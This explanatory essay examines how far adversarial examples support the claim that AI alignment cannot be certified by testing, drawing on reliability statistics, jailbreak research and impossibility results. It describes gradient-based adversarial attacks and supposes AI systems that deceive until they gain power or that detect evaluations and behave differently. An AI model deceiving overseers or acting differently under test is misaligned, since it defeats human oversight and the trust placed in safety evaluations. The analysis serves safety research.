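# How strongly adversarial examples support the claim that alignment cannot be certified by testing

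## What adversarial examples are and the argument built on them

An adversarial example is an input found by deliberately searching for one that makes a machine-learning model fail. It is usually very close to an input that the model handles correctly. The best-known cases are photographs. In one, changing every pixel of a picture of a panda by an amount too small to see, in the right pattern, made a program that had recognised the panda report a gibbon. Researchers have also found adversarial examples for speech recognition systems, malware detectors, Go-playing programs and chatbots.

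People who worry about the risks of advanced AI took up adversarial examples because they bear on safety testing. Developers decide whether a system is safe to release largely by testing it, and adversarial examples are failures in systems that had passed their tests, often with very high scores. If an image classifier can fail this way, an AI system might behave well through every safety evaluation and still fail far worse on inputs nobody tested. On this view, no amount of testing could certify a system as safe. Adversarial examples support some steps of this argument much better than others.

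### What a good score meant before 2013

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image's pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier has many adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. To train the network, engineers run labelled images through it and compute a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They then use calculus to compute the gradient, which gives how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. They adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many thousands of times.

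A large enough network can memorise its training images, so a low loss on them proves little about how it will do on new ones. Engineers therefore hold some labelled images back and score the finished network on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the simple trick that machine learning depends on. Researchers can do anything they like with the training set, and their models then compete on the test set. Most work in the field, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, has assumed that all the examples are drawn independently from the same source. If the inputs in later use also come from that source, the error rate on a large test set is a good estimate of the average error rate in use, but it doesn't show whether the network will classify any particular input correctly.

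By 2012, image classifiers had very good average scores. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained a system on 26,640 pictures of traffic signs and tested it on 12,569 others. It got 68 of them wrong, or 0.54 percent, while people made about twice as many errors. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its error rate was 0.23 percent, against roughly 0.2 percent for humans. Reassuringly, its mistakes tended to come with low confidence, and setting aside the least confident 6.67 percent of the traffic signs would have left a single error. These results did not establish that the system had learned what a traffic sign looks like more or less as a driver has, and struggled only with smudged or badly lit pictures, but at the time there was little reason to doubt it.

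### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reversed the training procedure by holding the network's parameters fixed and adjusting the image. For a given image and a wrong label of their choice, they looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network return that label. They could not solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, tuning the weight until the network returned the wrong label.

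The attack worked on every network and image the researchers tried. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of two small digit-reading networks to zero, though their normal test errors were only 1.54 and 1.64 percent. Random noise was far less damaging. Noise more than fifteen times as large left the digits hardly readable to a person, but a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes about a tenth the size of those used on the digits were enough to make AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier at the time, label a series of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches.

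To test whether these failures came from the quirks of one training run, Szegedy and his co-authors split the digits into two halves, trained a separate network of the same design on each, and showed one network the images they had made to fool the other. With the changes scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, 43 percent of the images fooled it, while noise of the same size produced 2.7 percent errors. Without the scaling, 5.9 percent of the images did. The failures carried over only in part, but they were clearly not limited to one network.

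Szegedy and colleagues end the paper by asking how a network that does so well on new images can fail on inputs very close to them. They tentatively suggest that such inputs are extremely improbable, so a test set hardly ever contains one, but that they lie close to virtually every test image, just as there is a fraction close to every number on the number line. They add that they do not know how often such inputs occur.

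A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search almost free. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the parameters, x the image and y its correct label. With ε at 0.25 on the digits, this single step raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 percent. The deeper network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 percent, so setting aside unsure cases, which would have worked for the traffic-sign reader, would have done little here. Adversarial training, which means training on such examples as they arise, cut the deeper network's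 error rate to 17.9 percent, though its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86 and 91 percent.

Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded from this that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. They described such classifiers as a "Potemkin village" that works well on natural data but fails on other inputs. The results do not require this interpretation, and other researchers have since explained them differently, but it is the one that entered the debate about AI risk.

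Adversarial examples are usually dated to 2013, which is a little unfair to security researchers. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the work back to 2004, when two groups showed that a spammer could get past a learned filter with a few well-chosen changes that left the message readable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a forerunner from 1988 and credits Biggio's group with finding the gradient attack independently in 2013. Spam filters had opponents from the beginning, though, and nobody thought they rivalled human judgement. The 2013 results were surprising because the changes were so small and the systems had seemed so good.

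### The definition, and one example by hand

Let f be a classifier and x an input whose correct label is y, with f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an input x + d such that

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y.

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change. It may be the largest change to any one pixel (the max norm) or the ordinary straight-line distance (the Euclidean norm). The budget ε has to be small enough that the correct label is certainly still y, which depends on the picture and how people see it, not on the model. With a larger budget, f(x + d) might differ from y because the picture has really become something else. Goodfellow and colleagues justified small budgets by noting that ordinary image files already discard differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to them. The definition also includes a threat model, which states what an attacker may do,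 in this case alter every pixel by a small amount.

Why should a small change do so much? A linear model shows the mechanism without any neural network at all. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Andrej Karpathy's post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* has a version with ten inputs that one can check by hand:

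| Input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Product | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −4 | −5 | 1 |
| Change to input | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The products sum to a score of −3, so the model gives the input a 5 percent chance of belonging to class 1. Suppose we raise each input value by 0.5 where its weight is positive and lower it by 0.5 where its weight is negative. Every product increases by 0.5, so the score rises from −3 to 2 and the probability rises to 88 percent.

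Half a unit is not tiny next to inputs of this size, but the change needed per input shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If each of n inputs changes by ε and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by ε·m·n. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the weights are still plus or minus one and the score is again −3, changing each pixel by only 0.0005 moves the score by 5.

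Random noise of the same size moves the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.0005, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by ε times the square root of n, or 0.05. Pushing it from −3 past zero would take a shift sixty times as large. A tester could sample noisy copies of the image indefinitely without seeing the label flip, while someone who knows the weights can flip it with one line of arithmetic. Even in this toy example, sampling and searching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model, and much of the later dispute about testing concerns this difference.

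The toy example assumes that the ordinary score stays at −3 however many pixels there are. A model whose scores on ordinary images also grew with the number of pixels would be harder to fool, so having many inputs makes the weakness possible but not inevitable. Among the linear digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tried, the one they penalised most for large weights needed changes more than twice as big to fool it as the one they penalised least. It was also less accurate, with 20 percent test error against 7.4 percent. The mechanism does occur in trained models, though. When Goodfellow's team applied their one-step method to a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent error, its error rose to 99 percent.

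### From image labels to conduct

An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked what design principles could keep the behaviour of increasingly autonomous systems in line with the interests of their operators. The worry about testing, as MIRI later put it in *The Problem*, is that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish without having human values.

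Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, distinguish testing from verification. Testing a system means running it in a number of conditions and watching for defects. Verifying it means producing a compelling argument that it will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. Certification by testing tries to reach verification through testing. The certifier concludes from observed behaviour alone, without mathematical proof, inspection of the model's internals, or safeguards that operate after release, that the system will not fail unacceptably in use, though it may make ordinary mistakes. That conclusion is about worst-case performance, which is how badly a system does on the worst input it could receive, but a test score measures average-case performance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences,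 treats worst-case performance as a separate axis of progress, worth measuring even when there is no attacker.

The same basic set-up applies to language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Engineers fit a model's parameters by gradient descent on a collection of text, train it further to answer as they would like, and then test it on a tiny fraction of the prompts it could receive. Searching for inputs that make the model fail also works. The closest equivalent to the altered panda image is a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

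The precise parts of the definition do not carry over from images to language models, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. An image attack needs a limit on how much the image can change, because turning a cat into an actual dog would not show that the classifier had made a mistake. A chatbot should never give out dangerous instructions whatever the prompt, so there is no such limit and any text counts as a possible attack. There is also no agreed formula for "harmful", and researchers commonly use another language model to judge the output, which attackers can fool too. Text comes in discrete pieces, which makes the gradient methods that work so well on pixels less effective, and at the time of writing Rando and his co-authors found that human experts still beat automatic search. Because training data covers most of the internet, properly held-out test sets hardly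 exist any more.

The argument therefore has two kinds of evidence. The image results are exact and easy to repeat, but they concern labels. The language-model results concern conduct, but people disagree about what counts as a failure. It takes a further argument to get from either kind of failure to misalignment, which concerns what a system pursues. A wrong label is a mistake about a picture, and a jailbroken chatbot has typically done what the user asked.

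### Five premises and three claims

Spelled out, the argument from adversarial examples to the limits of testing runs as follows.

1. A system can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs.
2. Learned systems typically contain such failures, capable systems included.
3. Searching for the failures and finding none does not show that none remain.
4. Something in deployment will reach them.
5. Some of the failures reached would be catastrophic and not mere errors.

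The early experiments provide much stronger evidence for some of these premises than for others. A single counterexample is enough for premise 1, and Szegedy's team produced one for every image they tried. That success rate also supports premise 2, at least for the classifiers of 2013. Whether premise 2 holds for much larger models trained to resist attack is an open empirical question. The discovery papers provide almost no evidence on premise 3, because their searches succeeded at once. Evidence about failed searches has to come from elsewhere, mainly from defences that seemed to work and were later broken.

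The early evidence arguably points against premise 4. If these inputs are so improbable that test sets never contain them, a deployed system that receives only similar data will hardly ever encounter them either, unless something searches for them. A human attacker could do this, and so might a second AI system being trained to score well with a learned evaluator, which is a model that grades its outputs. The early evidence doesn't support premise 5 either, because misclassifying an image as an ostrich harms no one.

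People who cite adversarial examples against testing have drawn at least three different conclusions. The weak claim is that good results on ordinary test inputs do not establish good behaviour on all inputs. It needs only premise 1. The middle claim is that even a determined search that finds no failures does not establish that none exist. It also needs premise 3. Premise 2 determines how worrying the middle claim is, because a search that finds nothing is fairly reassuring if hidden failures are rare but not if they are common.

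The strong claim is that a system that has passed its tests should still be expected to have a catastrophic failure that will occur in deployment. This requires all five premises to be true of the same failure. For example, a model might have millions of easy-to-find inputs that cause trivial mistakes, and a few inputs that cause catastrophic ones but are never encountered. Premises 2, 4 and 5 would each be true of some failure in that model, but the strong claim would be false.

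"Alignment cannot be certified by testing" is closer to the middle claim than to the strong one. Its defenders need to show only that tests give no good grounds for ruling out a catastrophic failure in deployment, not that one will happen.

Of the argument's proponents, the research nonprofit FAR.AI has worked out its consequences most fully. Its *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) holds that current systems are exploitable by default, that alignment schemes in which one model supervises another inherit the weakness, and that there is only a 20 percent chance of a solution before AI transforms the world. In a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, quoted by Zack M. Davis in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that the "weird squiggles" exposed by adversarial examples would survive any realistic increase in computing power. Nicholas Carlini,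 who has broken many published defences, has warned alignment researchers to learn from his field's poor record. Two works from 2026 reach related conclusions formally. Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* shows that a safe and an unsafe system can produce identical test transcripts when the unsafe one behaves differently only in situations the tests don't cover. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* reaches a similar limit for systems that can tell when they are being evaluated, but maintains that tests remain informative. Neither result depends on adversarial examples. The results establish that a hidden failure is possible, and the argument uses adversarial examples to persuade readers that this is a realistic concern.

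Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky, replying that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough model. In 2024, Davis tentatively thought the evidence was shifting toward Christiano's view. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is also more hopeful that alignment methods will keep pace with more capable models. According to the summary in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), Justin Gilmer, George Dahl and colleagues, who work in the field, complained that many of the threat models researchers use to motivate work on adversarial examples are unrealistic.

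## What a passed test can and cannot establish

The argument's opening premise, that a system can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs, would be true even if nobody had ever found an adversarial example, because any number of systems could behave identically on the tested inputs and differently on others. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan compares two chatbots. One has learned to tell people the truth. The other has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at a particular moment, and to lie after that. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching how they behave before that moment.

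Arvan's conclusion that safety tests provide at best an illusion of progress goes too far, because the same reasoning would rule out learning anything from experience. All the evidence that bread is nourishing fits equally well with bread that turns poisonous next week, but nothing known about bread makes that likely. It is more useful to ask how much a clean test record should lower our estimate of the risk. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that finding n failing inputs shows only that there are at least n, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper limit. Random sampling does provide a kind of upper limit, but on how often failures occur in use, not on how many inputs would cause them.

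### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that the system passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

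p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n tests with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a set of n tests would turn up a failure at least 95 percent of the time.

Ten million clean tests therefore give a bound of 3 failures in 10 million uses. For a system with a billion uses a day, that is up to 300 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't show it. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 trillion. A bound of 300 failures a day would be excellent if the failures were rude replies, but useless if each could kill thousands of people.

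The bound also holds only if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the system receives in use, because its failure rate depends on the mix of inputs. The linear model in the previous section hardly ever fails on images with random noise but always fails on images altered by someone who knows its weights. Ten million noisy images would therefore give an excellent bound for a deployment without attackers but no bound for one with them. The tests must also be independent, since ten million rewordings of a hundred prompts may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests. Finally, the bound assumes that graders recognise every failure. If they miss half, it doubles to 6/n.

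### Software that lives depend on

Engineers faced these numbers long before chatbots became a safety concern. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a typical requirement for aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand copies, and budgets rarely covered more than ten.

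Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six, and extended the trend. The program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft standard, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Redundancy helps much less if different versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. If three separately written versions each fail once in a million inputs, independently of one another, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Multiplying the small error rates of several AI monitors requires the same assumption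 of independence, which would be just as hard to test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. They imagined an observer with no useful opinion about a program's failure rate who has watched it run for a time t₀ without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

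t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a clean run gives only even odds of another clean run of the same length. In the earlier example, ten million clean tests give even odds that the first failure comes within the next ten million uses, which take less than fifteen minutes at a billion uses a day.

This is probably too pessimistic for some systems, because the imagined observer gives no weight to the possibility that the program is correct. Someone with good reasons to think it is correct may be more confident, but because of those reasons, not the test record. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which the program must have a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure, and the tester has time for only a thousand hours of testing. To conclude that the program meets the requirement, the tester essentially has to believe that it does before testing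 starts. Ordinary software also contains faults that testing is unlikely to reveal. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run many copies at once. A million copies would cut Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours of testing to about fourteen months. Three billion test conversations would be expensive but feasible for a firm that handles a billion a day. Three days of flawless service at that volume would also support a failure rate of one in a billion, but that test would be run on the public. A person or another model must also judge each answer, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

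Measuring reliability is still worthwhile. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Testing can support modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for British nuclear plants under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 representative trials without a failure would support that figure. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms so that its safety doesn't depend on the software being more reliable than that.

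### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Plain sampling is inefficient because it records only whether each test passed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million tests. Researchers have recently found ways to learn more from fewer tests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a model comes to failing tests that it passes. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question 999 times in 1,000 and give a harmful answer once. The chance of a harmful answer, called the question's elicitation probability, is then 0.001. An ordinary test samples one answer, so it would nearly always record a pass for this question, the same result as for a question whose elicitation probability is zero.

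The method begins by measuring this probability p for each of several hundred questions and converting it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores:

log(share of questions scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate more extreme ones, such as the score that only one question in 100,000 would exceed. To check the forecasts, they had another model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments they tracked the probability that the tested model would produce one specified harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling thousands of answers.

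Of the forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent came within a factor of ten. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72 percent did, and the average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The forecasts are still better than a pass-or-fail record, which would have given no estimate for the worst question.

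The method assumes that test questions and deployment questions come from the same source and that the line stays straight beyond the data. The deployments in the study were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas going from a thousand test questions to a billion uses is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Most important for alignment, the method works only if failures have near misses. Arvan's delayed liar has none, since its probability of lying is zero until the chosen moment. Similarly, if a model misbehaved only on seeing some rare phrase, the ten highest scores would not change unless the sample included something close to that phrase.

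Newer methods target rare failures more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples from a deliberately less safe version of a model, then corrects for the change. It can estimate harmful-output probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) worked in stages. At each stage they kept the prompts that produced the most extreme behaviour, explored similar ones, and tracked how improbable the stage was. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model would produce extremely long output. But they generated their prompts from a mathematical construction, and warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

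OpenAI has tried to fix the mismatch between tests and real use by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. Across 60 comparisons covering three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search in 35.2 cases per 100,000, compared with a predicted 1.7. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and Williams and colleagues expect to reduce it.

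This is about as close to representative testing as anyone has come, and it has much the same limits as testing had in 1993. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will do with a more capable model or with new tools. It would be more troubling if the model could distinguish tests from real use, because its behaviour in the tests might then not represent its behaviour in use.

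### Agarwal's impossibility argument

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) tries to generalize the limits of testing into a theorem about every possible verification procedure. Such a procedure labels a system "aligned" or "unaligned". It is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that no procedure can be all three when alignment has to hold over an unlimited range of inputs.

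A verification procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. One that always returns "aligned" is complete and very fast, but unsound. Exact solvers for small networks are sound and complete for simple properties, but may take impossibly long. Other tools quickly give sound guarantees for a limited region of inputs, but leave everything outside it uncertified.

Agarwal gives two independent reasons why no procedure can have all three properties, and the one that concerns testing is the statistical barrier. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. If an aligned system and a misaligned one respond identically to all of them, the procedure must give both the same verdict. It then either approves the misaligned system, which makes it unsound, or rejects the aligned one, which makes it incomplete.

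Agarwal's theorem depends almost entirely on Assumption 2, which states that for every finite set of inputs there are two systems that agree on that set and differ in alignment. Anyone who doubted that finite tests cannot settle whether a system is aligned would doubt this assumption for the same reason. Agarwal defends it by arguing that if finitely many observations could settle the question, being aligned would just mean passing the test. That seems right for open-ended systems, but it means the theorem mostly restates Arvan's pair of chatbots in formal terms.

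The accompanying example is more revealing, though perhaps not in the way Agarwal intended. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. A system has a single parameter θ and outputs 1 if the input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will see both systems output 1 on every test.

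But the tester knows the definition of alignment and can settle almost every case with one query, at 0.05. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. An output of 0 means that it is misaligned, unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's general lower bound on the number of wrongly rejected systems avoids this problem by putting the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems at a point the tester hasn't queried. Random sampling with five thousand inputs would also tell these two systems apart more than 99 times in 100, because alignment in this example depends on average behaviour.

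So a finite number of queries can be enough. A tester who knows how the system can vary and where the dividing line falls needs only one. With a large neural network, nobody knows either, and the failures of interest may take up so little of the input space that random sampling won't find them. Agarwal's proof also assumes that the procedure can only query the system, although the definition gives it the system itself. A procedure that could inspect the example system's internals could read θ directly. The statistical barrier therefore limits certification by testing, but it doesn't rule out certificates that draw on a system's internals.

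### What the hardness results add

Agarwal's other obstacle, the semantic barrier, does apply to procedures that examine a network's internals. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete for networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Roughly, this means that checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a quick general method for finding one would also give quick methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The barrier depends on there being no such method, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

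If P ≠ NP, the NP-completeness of verification means that no method runs in polynomial time on every network. It doesn't mean that verification must take exponential time, though a running time well short of exponential can still be impractically long.

Agarwal applies Rice's theorem (1953) to systems that could carry out any computation given unlimited memory. By this theorem, no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

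These results concern methods that must work on every system, but a developer needs to verify only one system and can choose a design that is easier to verify. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary programs too, and programmers still prove that particular sorting routines always sort their input correctly.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) grants that these are worst-case results but still relies on them, including Agarwal's, to argue that nobody can generally certify a system as aligned across open-ended deployment. Großmann's argument about scale is more persuasive. Even very rare failures will happen when people use a system millions of times, and a system that can copy itself might spread a single failure widely. Großmann accepts that approximate alignment is good enough for many applications, but answers that rare failures can accumulate. They can, but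 whether they add up to something terrible depends on the kind of failure. A thousand wrong answers given to a thousand different people, for example, may never combine into a larger harm.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If nobody can certify an AI system, it seems that nobody can certify aircraft software or a surgeon either. Yet it is reasonable for people to board aeroplanes and undergo operations, so an argument implying otherwise would presumably contain a mistake.

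Aircraft engineers largely accept the argument. Littlewood and Strigini quote the certification guidelines for airliner software, which set no numerical limit on errors because no available method could support one at the level required. The guidelines call for good practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini consider well short of the assurance needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, contains a similar admission about showing ultra-high reliability through statistical testing. Confidence in airliners also has to come from sources other than clean test runs, such as simple designs, small changes from trusted predecessors, safety functions kept separate from everything else, and years of service.

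Much of this is hard to reproduce for a large neural network. The design is not simple in the relevant sense, since nobody chose the parameters one by one, and a new model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody planned. A developer's good record helps less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all we know about a method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine aligned models in a row, the tenth would still have a one-in-eleven chance of being misaligned, and this assumes somebody could tell that the first nine were aligned.

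No examination shows that a surgeon will behave well in every situation, and society doesn't rely on examinations alone. Arvan's article ends by recommending for AI the methods that already work on people, namely police, armies and social pressure. We also know a great deal about what people are like, so we can reasonably infer more from a surgeon's good record than the record itself contains. A surgeon's hidden flaw harms that surgeon's patients, whereas a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy.

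The objection shows that trust can be reasonable without proof, which is enough to defeat Arvan's strongest conclusion. But its examples of aircraft and surgeons don't show that test results alone can justify trust, because our trust in them has never rested on test results alone.

Even a proof would give only conditional assurance because, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, it applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from the position that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state exactly what it covers. A developer might claim, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations like last month's will contain a certain kind of deception. About 300,000 representative, reliably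 graded tests with no such deception would support that claim. No feasible number of tests would support the claim that a system will never do anything catastrophic, whatever people ask of it.

### What adversarial examples add

Arvan's delayed liar is possible, as is bread that turns poisonous on Tuesday, but nothing so far gives any reason to think that a particular trained network contains hidden failures. Someone might reasonably reply that training tends to produce regular functions, that a network which correctly reads thousands of unfamiliar digits has probably learned to read digits, and that bizarre exceptions are unlikely. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, this is a strong prior belief, and if it is strong enough, a modest number of tests without a failure can justify a lot of confidence. This was a sensible view of image classifiers in 2012.

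Adversarial examples are evidence against that prior. Szegedy and colleagues found a failure close to every image they tried, though nobody had planted any. Hidden failures were common in these classifiers, not just logically possible.

The discovery of adversarial examples did not change the estimated error rate on ordinary images, which random sampling had measured well. But it removed a reason to expect that a classifier that did well on the sampled images would also do well on others that look just like them. That makes it harder to justify expecting good performance in unfamiliar situations. How far this applies to other systems depends on why the failures occur.

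## Why adversarial examples exist and whether people have them too

If the image classifiers of 2013 failed because they were too small or were trained on too few pictures, later systems might not share the weakness. But if the weakness comes from learning by example itself, later systems probably do share it, and premise 2 holds for learned systems in general. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and there may well be several.

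### Patterns that people do not notice

Training rewards a classifier for predicting labels correctly, whichever patterns in the images it uses to do so. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. They use the word feature for any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

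E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change d:

E[min over d of y · f(x + d)] > 0

A feature that meets only the first condition raises the test score but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

To test whether real photographs contain such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help a network learn to classify normal photographs. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, picked a random new label for each picture, and altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary trained network would give it that label. An altered photograph of a dog might still look exactly like a dog, but the network would classify it as a cat, so they labelled it a cat in the new training set. They then trained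 a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

The fresh network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. The visible animals had almost no connection with the labels in the new training set, so the network must have learned from the alterations. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, learning them would not have helped with unaltered photographs. Real photographs of cats must therefore contain traces of the patterns that made the first network label the dog a cat. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible shape consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The fresh network still scored 43.7 percent.

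This would also explain why one network's adversarial examples often fool another: networks trained on similar photographs pick up the same fragile patterns.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the classifier has learned a concept that matches ours on natural photographs but differs elsewhere. A larger test set from the same source would not reveal the difference, because the test photographs contain the fragile patterns too. The same could happen wherever training data contain predictive patterns that the developers did not intend. For instance, a chatbot trained on human ratings might learn cues that usually accompany a good answer instead of what makes it good. This explanation is probably the most worrying one for alignment, because neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model would obviously help.

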